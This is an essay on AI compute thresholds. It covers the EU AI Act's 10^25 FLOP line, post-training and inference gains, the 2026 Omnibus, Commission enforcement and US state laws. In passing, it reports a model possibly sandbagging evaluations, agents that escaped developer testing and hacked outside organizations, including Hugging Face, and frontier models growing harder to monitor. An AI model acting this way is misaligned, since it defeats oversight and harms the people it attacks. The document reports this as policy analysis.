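A fixed threshold covers more models each year even if the largest runs stop growing, because more companies can afford to cross it. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler counted one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported crossing 10^25, and a few others, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, that outsiders estimated had crossed it. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The number added each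 year also grows, so the burden on regulators increases faster over time.

These forecasts are uncertain. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals ran from 25 models to 2,007. A range that wide is little help to a regulator who has to hire staff to assess the models.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is therefore becoming too narrow for finding models with the abilities that worried people in 2023, because developers can reach those abilities with much less compute. It is also becoming too broad for finding the most advanced models of the day, since a training run of that size no longer puts a developer near the frontier.

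A regulator could correct either fault by moving the threshold, but the two corrections go in opposite directions. To keep covering the capability that 10^25 FLOP produced in December 2023, the threshold would have had to fall to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by August 2026. To stay as close to the largest runs as it was in 2023, it would have had to rise to between 4 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The higher threshold is 750 to 1,400 times the lower one, or several thousand times if g is 6.

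### Reasons to lower the line and reasons to raise it

Better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also let startups and academics train capable models, and a lower threshold would bring those groups under rules written for a few rich companies. Heim and Koessler noted that the burden on small developers, and on the officials who would have to oversee them, could justify raising the threshold instead.

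A lower price per operation lets more organizations pay for 10^25 operations, but it does not change what those operations can produce. Cheaper chips therefore strengthen the case for raising the threshold, but not for lowering it.

The danger a capability poses also depends on how society adapts to it. A model that can find flaws in software is alarming when nobody has defences against it, but two years later maintainers may have used similar models to fix most of the flaws. Heim and Koessler concluded that gains in efficiency set only an upper limit on how fast regulators might need to lower a threshold. If defences improve quickly enough, the threshold can stay where it is or go up. They also allowed that a given ability could become more dangerous if malicious users become more numerous or more willing to use AI.

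Assessing a powerful model takes scarce expertise, and a regulator that has to assess hundreds will do it badly. Erben and colleagues thought a threshold works best when it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they advised the EU to raise its threshold. They warned that lowering it would also capture old models. A threshold of 5 × 10^23 would catch a model from several years ago that used a lot of compute but achieved little, unless the rule also specified when a model must have been built.

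Some writers have proposed thresholds that adjust automatically. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, suggested resetting the threshold each year to a percentile of the models released. Erben and colleagues considered setting it at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Either approach would spare legislators from having to revise the threshold, but both follow the frontier and so settle the dispute over whether to raise it in favour of doing so. Erben and colleagues also noted that leading companies could influence a threshold tied to the largest run by choosing what to disclose, and that developers in general might find it harder to plan.

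The disagreement is about what the threshold is for, which Erben and colleagues listed among the questions that regulators still had to answer. People who mainly fear an ability that no model has had before will want to monitor the most advanced models and can let the threshold rise. But if the main fear is that a known ability will spread to many people, it doesn't matter which model had it first. If a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, the hundredth such model is as worrying as the first, and it may well come from a less careful developer.

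Erben and colleagues favored monitoring the frontier. They preferred to use other legal means to address the spread of older abilities, and to lower thresholds only as a last resort. That seems sensible for a small office, but a compute threshold would then no longer address the cheap models that are the concern in step 4 of the argument.

### What the count leaves out

Revising the threshold would solve the problem only if training compute remained the main source of a model's capabilities. It now accounts for less of them, because developers can improve a finished model in several ways that add little or nothing to its training-compute total.

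After pre-training, developers adjust a model's parameters further in post-training, for example by training it on good answers or rewarding it for correct solutions. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave this stage out when counting training compute. It usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of, though it could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more pre-training compute would. DeepSeek then used about 20% of its compute budget on post-training for R1, its reasoning model. Heim had changed his approach by 2025, when he co-wrote a study for the Joint Research Centre that recommends counting all computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters, whatever the stage. He and his co-authors admitted that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen the shift.

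Erben and colleagues also wrote that compute thresholds would become useless if developers stopped building bigger models and kept improving old ones with post-training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this. Later in 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. OpenAI has published neither figure. GPT-5 was more capable on most tests, so ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order, though one company's choice in one year does not amount to a trend.

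**Compute at run time.** A developer can also let a finished model work longer on each question, for instance by writing out more reasoning or by trying many answers and keeping the best. Researchers call this inference compute. Ord offered a rule of thumb for comparing it with pre-training, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

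Each tenfold increase in compute per question improves performance about as much as 0.7 orders of magnitude more training compute. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times more compute per question, the gain is therefore equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, and the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. That is about 100 times the EU's threshold, though the model's actual training compute is only a tenth of it.

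Ord added a caveat that weakens the example. Many techniques stop helping after a certain point, and a model from GPT-4's generation might make poor use of 100,000 times more compute. But he thought the limit was moving quickly, since OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The extra compute also helps far more with some tasks than others. It helps most with mathematics and programming, because the model can check its answers, and with tasks that take people a long time.

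A few months before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, Heim and Koessler expected improvements made after pre-training to be incremental and not to let a model skip several generations of scaling. By Ord's figures, such a skip is possible for some tasks, but the user has to pay for the extra compute on every question. That cost makes misuse by poor or casual users less likely but leaves well-funded ones largely unaffected.

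Adding run-time compute to the count would be hard because, unlike training compute, it isn't fixed for each model but depends on who is using the model and for what. Ord pointed out that existing rules try to regulate dangerous objects, while a combined threshold would regulate dangerous uses. He considered extending the rules to models above about 10^24 FLOP whose developers had trained them to benefit from long reasoning, but he disliked losing a bright line. Erben and colleagues left run-time compute out because it is used downstream, after the developer has finished.

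**Distillation and synthetic data.** A developer can train a small model on a larger one's output, giving it much of the larger model's skill without a comparable training run. Ord described a stronger version of this method, which Google's DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program began with a network that suggested promising moves. Combining the network with a search procedure that looked many moves ahead produced much better play than the network alone, but more slowly. DeepMind had the combination play 25,000 games against itself and trained the network to predict the moves the combination chose. The improved network then guided a new search, and the cycle repeated.

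How much of the compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards a model's total depends on the definition. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute a company uses to generate general-purpose synthetic text from the total of the model trained on it. They reasoned that the text can serve many models, much like text written by people, and that an auditor could hardly tell which model had produced it. The AI Act's preamble, however, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

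The choice of arithmetic also affects the compute total. BitNet, a 2023 design, uses parameters so simple that the computer can replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues estimated that for such models, the factor of 6 in the standard formula for training compute might fall to about 0.16. This figure is rough because they derived it from the energy each operation uses, but it would cut the reported total for a model of the same size by a factor of 38.

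Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for all improvements that do not come from the base model. These include inference gains and systems gains, which come from the software around a model, often called scaffolding. Scaffolding can give a model tools, break up a job with instructions, or have several copies divide the work and check each other. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, became the first such agent to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the maker. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic. Building a scaffold costs little compared with pre-training, and anyone can use a recipe once it is published.

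Asset gains come from things that most people cannot obtain, such as classified data on weapons or undisclosed software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues could not say how large these gains might be because the assets are secret. They cited research in which specialized data improved a model's performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

These gains can also combine. A cyber agent may use its tools to recognize a vulnerability and extra run-time compute to search thousands of programs for it. The developer cannot test all such combinations before release, because other people will invent some of them afterward. Goemans and colleagues therefore doubted that any scheme based mainly on pre-release testing can be enough. This is a problem for capability thresholds as well as compute thresholds.

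Most of these authors work for a company that rules on models would bind, so a reader may discount their views a little. But they wanted measures aimed at systems, companies, AI agents and cloud providers in addition to such rules, not in place of them, and they accepted that the base model might remain the main constraint on what a system can do.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds have long known that training compute becomes a less useful measure over time. Sastry and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), conceded that progress in hardware and software would gradually weaken many ways of governing AI through compute. Heim and Koessler called training compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for risk. They defended it only as a first filter for choosing which models a regulator should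 examine. The safeguards a developer needs would then depend on tests of the model.

Defenders of compute thresholds argue largely from the weaknesses of the alternatives. Capability tests come closer to measuring what regulators care about, but developers cannot run them until a model exists. The tests also cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, and a company, or conceivably the model itself, could underperform on purpose (sandbagging). A threshold based on the number of users cannot be applied until after release. Effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gains from better algorithms, would in principle keep a threshold from going out of date as algorithms improve. But everyone would have to agree on how fast algorithms are improving, and outsiders cannot check a model's effective compute without learning the company's trade secrets.

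Raw compute avoids these difficulties, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. The count is also accurate enough for legal purposes. For Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. An error of that size hardly matters next to a threefold decay each year.

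Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of Cohere, objected that no policy had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. She also showed that a model's size was a poor guide to its quality. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, on a public leaderboard. Larger models did tend to produce more toxic text and leak more private data, she noted, but this was already true far below either threshold. She argued that governments had set the thresholds to guard against harms they imagined from future models, while neglecting the harms of models already in use. She preferred an index that combined several measures of risk.

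Her comparisons are less damaging to compute thresholds than they first appear, because they use parameter counts, and training compute also depends on the amount of text. They also compare newer models with older ones, so they show that a threshold decays over time more than they show that compute fails to separate models built in the same year. Her employer, Cohere, also had an interest in the question, since it specialized in models much smaller than those of its American rivals. Its policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds*, which draws on her essay, urged governments to consider thresholds that adjust over time.

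Erben and colleagues replied to Hooker point by point. They answered her objection about small but capable models by noting that the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as carrying systemic risk even when it falls below the threshold. This concedes the substance of her objection, which is that the threshold misses such models. The Commission would still need staff who can spot them among the thousands of models that developers release. Erben and colleagues agreed with Hooker that the number is arbitrary, and proposed to justify it by how many leading models it selects.

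Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, objected to the incentives a compute threshold creates. American law regulates banks more strictly as they grow, which works tolerably because banks want to grow. But companies already want to cut their compute costs, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Ball saw two bad options for setting the threshold. If it rises with the frontier, it covers only the largest firms, which he thought were already the most careful. If it stays at about 10^26, much of the industry eventually crosses it.

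The evidence that a threshold encourages companies to cut training compute is mixed. Up to 2024, the leading companies became more efficient but still used more compute each year, because a more capable model was worth more to them than a cheaper one. Heim and Koessler also distinguished evading a threshold from making progress in algorithms. A company that cuts compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model than it could otherwise have built, while better algorithms help everyone whether or not a threshold exists. Ball's argument is stronger for developers whose planned model is just above the threshold, and for those that can make up for less training compute with post-training or run-time compute.

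Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models had consistently been those that used the most training compute. GPT-5 appears to be an exception, and if there are more, thresholds will start to miss models at the frontier, which is worse than missing cheap copies of old ones. Ord thought that rapid growth in run-time compute threatened to make training-compute thresholds fail altogether. He suspected that OpenAI's deep research tool, built on o3, already outperformed a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP while technically remaining below that threshold.

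How much an outdated threshold matters depends on what the law requires of a company whose model crosses it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) separates rules that forbid or restrict a model from rules that require only a process, such as registering it with the government. If a threshold triggers a ban, putting it in the wrong place does real damage, and regulators would need careful analysis and the power to adjust the criteria. Registration creates only some paperwork for the developer of a harmless model, and it tells the government who is training what. The paper adds that compute or cost may be the only usable proxy until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. Ball, who wanted to stop using thresholds to trigger the regulation of models, would still have accepted reporting requirements for the very largest training runs.

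## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and the attempts to update them

The AI Act is the main test of step 3 of the argument, which claims that rules take years to write and are slow to revise. The Act fits the first half of that claim but only partly fits the second. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and could first fine the developer of a general-purpose model in August 2026, 63 months later. Legislators expected the 10^25 threshold to go out of date and gave the Commission the power to change it without a new law. France, Germany and several experts pressed for a change, and the Commission had apparently made none by late November 2026. Yet in the same year the EU amended other parts of the Act within eight months of the Commission proposing the changes.

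### From proposal to enforcement

| Date | Stage | Months since the proposal | Leading models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal, which has no chapter on general-purpose models | 0 | GPT-3 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 | GPT-3.5 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its own text, with duties for "foundation models" | 26 | GPT-4 |
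| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the final terms, including the 10^25 threshold | 32 | GPT-4 Turbo; Google announces Gemini Ultra |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4; GPT-5 follows within a week |
| August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine | 63 | Claude Mythos |

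GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirtieth of the later threshold of 10^25, so in 2021 the Commission had no model near the threshold to consider. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, credits the chapter on general-purpose models to the Parliament and to the Council, where national governments vote. The Parliament's text of June 2023 covered all "foundation models", its term for much the same kind of model, and had no compute threshold. Negotiators added the threshold in the final negotiations.

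Negotiation took nearly 32 of the 63 months, and finishing and publishing the text took almost eight more. The remaining 24 were a delay that the legislators chose, with one year for companies to prepare and another before the Commission could enforce the rules. Training compute kept growing in the meantime. The first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. That was 14 months after negotiators had settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and six months before anyone had to comply.

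Companies have even longer, until August 2027, to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. By then, most of these models will probably have few users. The news site Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that a developer's name alone doesn't show which duties apply, because they also depend on the model's type and release date.

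### How Article 51 classifies a model

Under the Act, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Using a lot of compute to train a model is not enough by itself. Because the test compares a model with the most advanced ones, it cannot go out of date in the way a fixed number can. Regulators apply it with benchmarks and other technical tools, according to Article 51 on ai-act-law.eu.

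The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and it is up to the developer to show otherwise. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can attach an argument that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, which the Commission accepts or rejects. A developer would be most likely to argue this if its model had turned out less capable than expected for the compute used. Erben and colleagues thought that developers should notify the Commission when they commit resources to the pre-training run, and that the Commission should clarify how certain they must be by then that they will cross the threshold.

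The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, how autonomously the model can act, and the tools it can use. The developer can later ask the Commission to reconsider.

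Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a measure by which the Commission changes limited parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. The Parliament or the Council can block it within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Act's preamble calls 10^25 an "initial" threshold, which shows that the legislators expected the Commission to use this power. But the Act sets no deadline, and the Commission itself judges when a change is necessary.

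The paragraph also gives improved algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change. Improved algorithms can be a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is only a reason to raise it. Reflecting the state of the art sounds much more like keeping pace with the most advanced models, and so does a definition that compares each model with them. On this reading, the text supports those who want a higher threshold. Cheap models with dangerous abilities, the worry in step 4, would then be covered only if the Commission designated them one by one.

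### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI's database lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Only four had been released or announced by the end of 2023: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. The list ends around mid-2025, so the number today must be higher. Epoch named another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. It did not count fine-tuned versions of a model separately.

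Many of these estimates are rough. Epoch rated nine of the 33 as high-precision, mostly because the developer had published the number of parameters and the amount of data, or enough about its hardware. It estimated many others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models whose compute was known. It called ten entries speculative and gave no figure for eight of them. They include o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are among the models a regulator would most want to know about.

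So outsiders cannot apply the threshold reliably, and the Commission relies on companies to declare how much compute they used. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell raised this in an open letter to EU leaders in autumn 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they wanted the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results.

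Epoch AI's list also provides a rough check on the proposal by Erben and colleagues that a threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, 12 took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold at that level would have covered 12 to 20 models in mid-2025, depending on how many of the eight models without an estimate were also above it. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered two to ten. But Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Raising the threshold once, to 10^26, would therefore have covered slightly too few models in 2025 and would cover too many again within two years.

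### The argument over a new threshold

The dispute was public before the duties began. On 30 July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, that the Commission would brief national governments on its plans to update the threshold. The briefing was planned for 18 September at the AI Board, where those governments coordinate their work on the Act. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

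Epoch's figures show France's interest in a higher threshold. Mistral, a French company, is the only European developer on the list. Epoch estimated Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25, though with low precision. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have freed both models from the presumption and still covered every leading American company.

Support for a change came from experts as well as from governments with firms to protect. Bertuzzi named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist well known for warning about catastrophic risks from AI, among the experts who favored revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already contains a rebuttal for exceptional cases, so they presumably wanted one that companies could use more easily.

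The Commission also arranged outside advice through its Joint Research Centre, which ran a pool of 15 external experts from September 2024 to June 2025. The experts produced six studies. One, by Erben and colleagues, recommended regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Others covered how to identify high-impact capabilities from benchmarks and how to use a model's reach as a sign of systemic risk. The studies carry a disclaimer that they do not bind the Commission.

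In February 2026 journalists saw an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating a model as carrying systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarized the same document and listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities, adding that a lower priority did not necessarily rule out adoption that year.

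These accounts are compatible, but the combination is odd. If the Commission raises the threshold, a larger number of capable models will fall below it, and designation will be the only way to bring them back in. Epoch's 33 models already include none from DeepSeek. If the Commission raised the threshold but delayed the criteria for designation, it would exclude more models before it was ready to designate them.

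By 9 April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably cross the 10^25 threshold in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments had urged a change. He described the issue as a test of how an adaptable rule fits with legal predictability. Companies planning a training run want to know whether the rules will apply to it, but this is a stronger reason against lowering the threshold than against raising it, because a higher threshold mainly removes duties.

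There is little sign that the Commission has acted since. The AI Board met on 18 November 2026, 14 months after the date set for the briefing on the threshold. The topics that Uuk listed from the Commission's summary of the meeting included industrial AI, road tests of autonomous vehicles and a review of recent technology, but not the threshold. Sixteen months after the first report of a plan to update it, the threshold appears unchanged since December 2023.

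The same seems to be true of designation below the threshold, although some headlines suggest otherwise. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act (The National Law Review, *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That category covers search services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its duties also concern "systemic risks", but there the term refers to risks such as illegal content, harm to minors and effects on elections. The designation does not show whether a model comes under Article 51.

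### What the code and the guidelines settled without new law

The Commission filled in a good deal of detail while the threshold stayed the same. In July 2025 it published a code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts had drafted in consultation with companies and other groups. The code came out 11 months after the Act entered into force, ten weeks after the 2 May deadline, and about three weeks before companies had to comply with the Act's rules for these models.

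The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant only for companies whose models carry systemic risk. The Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and cyberattack. The code turns these broad duties into procedures. Under Commitment 8, for example, a company has to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk, give those people enough money, staff and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

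Even that left room for doubt, and in October 2026 the European Commission published a report on this one commitment out of ten, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It interprets four kinds of responsibility that a company has to allocate: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a checklist. The Commission did not need a vote to issue this guidance. A company's board can also keep the same allocation when its next model comes out, because it does not depend on the model's capabilities or training compute.

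The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the size at which a model falls under the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI, which the Act had left open. The threshold is about 10^23 FLOP of training compute, provided the model can do a wide range of tasks, so a system for weather forecasting or transcription does not count. GPT-3 would have exceeded it in 2020. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article from 2026, noted that the threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP, is 100 times higher. Both thresholds can go out of date. The Commission can revise its own guidelines at any time, but it needs a delegated act to change the systemic-risk threshold, which is in the Act itself.

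Flexible instruments like these are also weaker. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta has. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A company that does not sign is still bound by the Act but must show compliance another way.

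Signing the code does not give a company full legal security either, because the Act presumes compliance only for companies that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models as of October 2026, 26 months after the Act entered into force. The record on standards for the Act's other rules gives little reason to expect quick results. The Commission requested those in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, which is more than three times as long as it took to draft the code.

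### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Those other rules cover high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a legal commentary from June 2026, compared a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a general-purpose model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that could fit into many machines. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but by late 2025 the standards were not ready, and neither were many of the national authorities.

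The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal and six days before the old deadline.

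The EU's fastest revision of the Act mostly postponed deadlines. The rules for systems such as recruitment software now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028, 12 months later. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems, called the changes more cosmetic than real and wrote that Brussels had only bought itself more time. Her complaint is fair for high-risk systems. The revision mainly gave more time to other parts of the EU's regulatory system that had fallen behind.

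The Omnibus also responds to new technology by banning AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the preamble, developments since the Act's adoption, including the spread of "nudification" apps, made the ban necessary. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported, a little over 12 months after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Legislators did not need a technical threshold, because the harm to the person depicted does not depend on the size of the model. The ban covers systems built to make such material, and systems that foreseeably make it and lack reasonable safeguards.

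The timetable for general-purpose models stayed the same. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists their duties as applying since August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine as applying since August 2026. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions the postponement, the ban and simpler paperwork for smaller companies, but no change to the compute threshold. Bertuzzi had reported in 2025 that the Commission preferred not to tie the threshold to its wider simplification of digital rules.

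The Omnibus is therefore evidence against a strong version of step 3. With a deadline only months away, the Commission, the Parliament and the Council changed a long and contested law in eight months. Changing the threshold would have been much easier, because the Commission could have adopted a delegated act without needing the Parliament or the Council to vote in favor. The delay seems to have had more to do with priorities than with procedure, since the Commission had no deadline for deciding and the people who wanted a change wanted it for different reasons.

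### The first information requests and the Commission's defence

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, order a company to correct problems, restrict a model's availability in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, noted that the Commission could evaluate models before release. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, first used these powers on 29 August.

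The Commission sent two sets of formal requests for information, which companies must answer or risk a fine, according to a legal note on Mondaq. One set covered safety, security, independent outside evaluation of models, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The duty to publish that summary had applied for almost 13 months by then, though companies with older models still had time to comply.

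If the answers are unsatisfactory, the AI Office can test the model itself and then order changes. It probably lacks the staff to do this for many models at once. Soares reported that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. That was about one safety specialist for each model on Epoch's list, which was already a year old. The Commission had asked for 38 more people, but hiring them depended on the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

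The first set of requests suggests that the office has done so. It can get much of the effect of a higher threshold by choosing which companies to question, without any formal change. This works less well for a company with an older model slightly above the 10^25 threshold, which must still meet every duty and has no guarantee that the office won't check.

In October 2026 Virkkunen defended the Act's ability to keep up with AI. Arab 48 reported her as saying that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control, that the rules covered a model's whole life cycle, and that the Commission could draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. Her argument has some force. Compute determines which companies have the heavier duties, but the duties, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, do not refer to any level of technology. The Mondaq commentary on large models made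 a similar case and pointed out that the Act, which dates from 2024, already names the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities as a systemic risk. In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos because of its ability to find and exploit such vulnerabilities.

Some unexpected support also came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and for outside evaluators to examine its models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observed that much of what Amodei proposed had been law in Europe since August 2025, and that Amodei had not mentioned this. But a legal duty is worth less than an evaluator with access, and the Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026.

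Events in July 2026 posed a more serious difficulty for Virkkunen's defence. Days before the Commission's powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe had been silent about the incident. By mid-October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November, about four months after the attack, the Commission sent the two companies further questions.

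The legal problem is that these agents escaped while their developers were testing them. The Act's duties for general-purpose models centre on placing a model on the market, and it is disputed how far they apply to a model that customers cannot yet use. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases may still come under the Act. If so, the Commission can act on the existing text. If not, the compute threshold is not the cause of the gap, because the leading models of both companies are very probably above 10^25 and would be covered at 10^26 as well. Legislators in 2023 worried more about what a model could do after release than about what it might do before.

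In November, without waiting for an answer on that point, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. According to Uuk's summary of the request, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

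## Thresholds in American frontier AI laws and chip export controls

About six weeks before the EU's negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told companies to report to the government on any model they trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The order is no longer in force, but three states have put its threshold into law, and the main frontier AI bill in Congress uses it too. The states wrote their laws within months, which counts against the claim in step 3 that rules take years to write. The claim that rules are slow to revise holds up better, since legislators have drafted five such texts since 2023 and all five use 10^26.

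Officials who control exports of computers and chips, by contrast, have revised their technical limits repeatedly since the early 1990s, at one point three times in 12 months. Their record shows the benefits and drawbacks of frequent revision.

### Six American rules

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Compute line | Cost or revenue line | What counts as training | Who can revise the definitions | Status |
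|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Not defined | Commerce Department, regularly and as needed | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Over $100 million in computing; over $10 million for fine-tuning | The original run, with a separate line for fine-tuning | A state agency, every year from 2027, for the compute lines only | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
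| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | The Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department from January 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state office from 2028 | Amended in March 2026; applies from January 2027 |
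| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency from 2029 | Takes effect in January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
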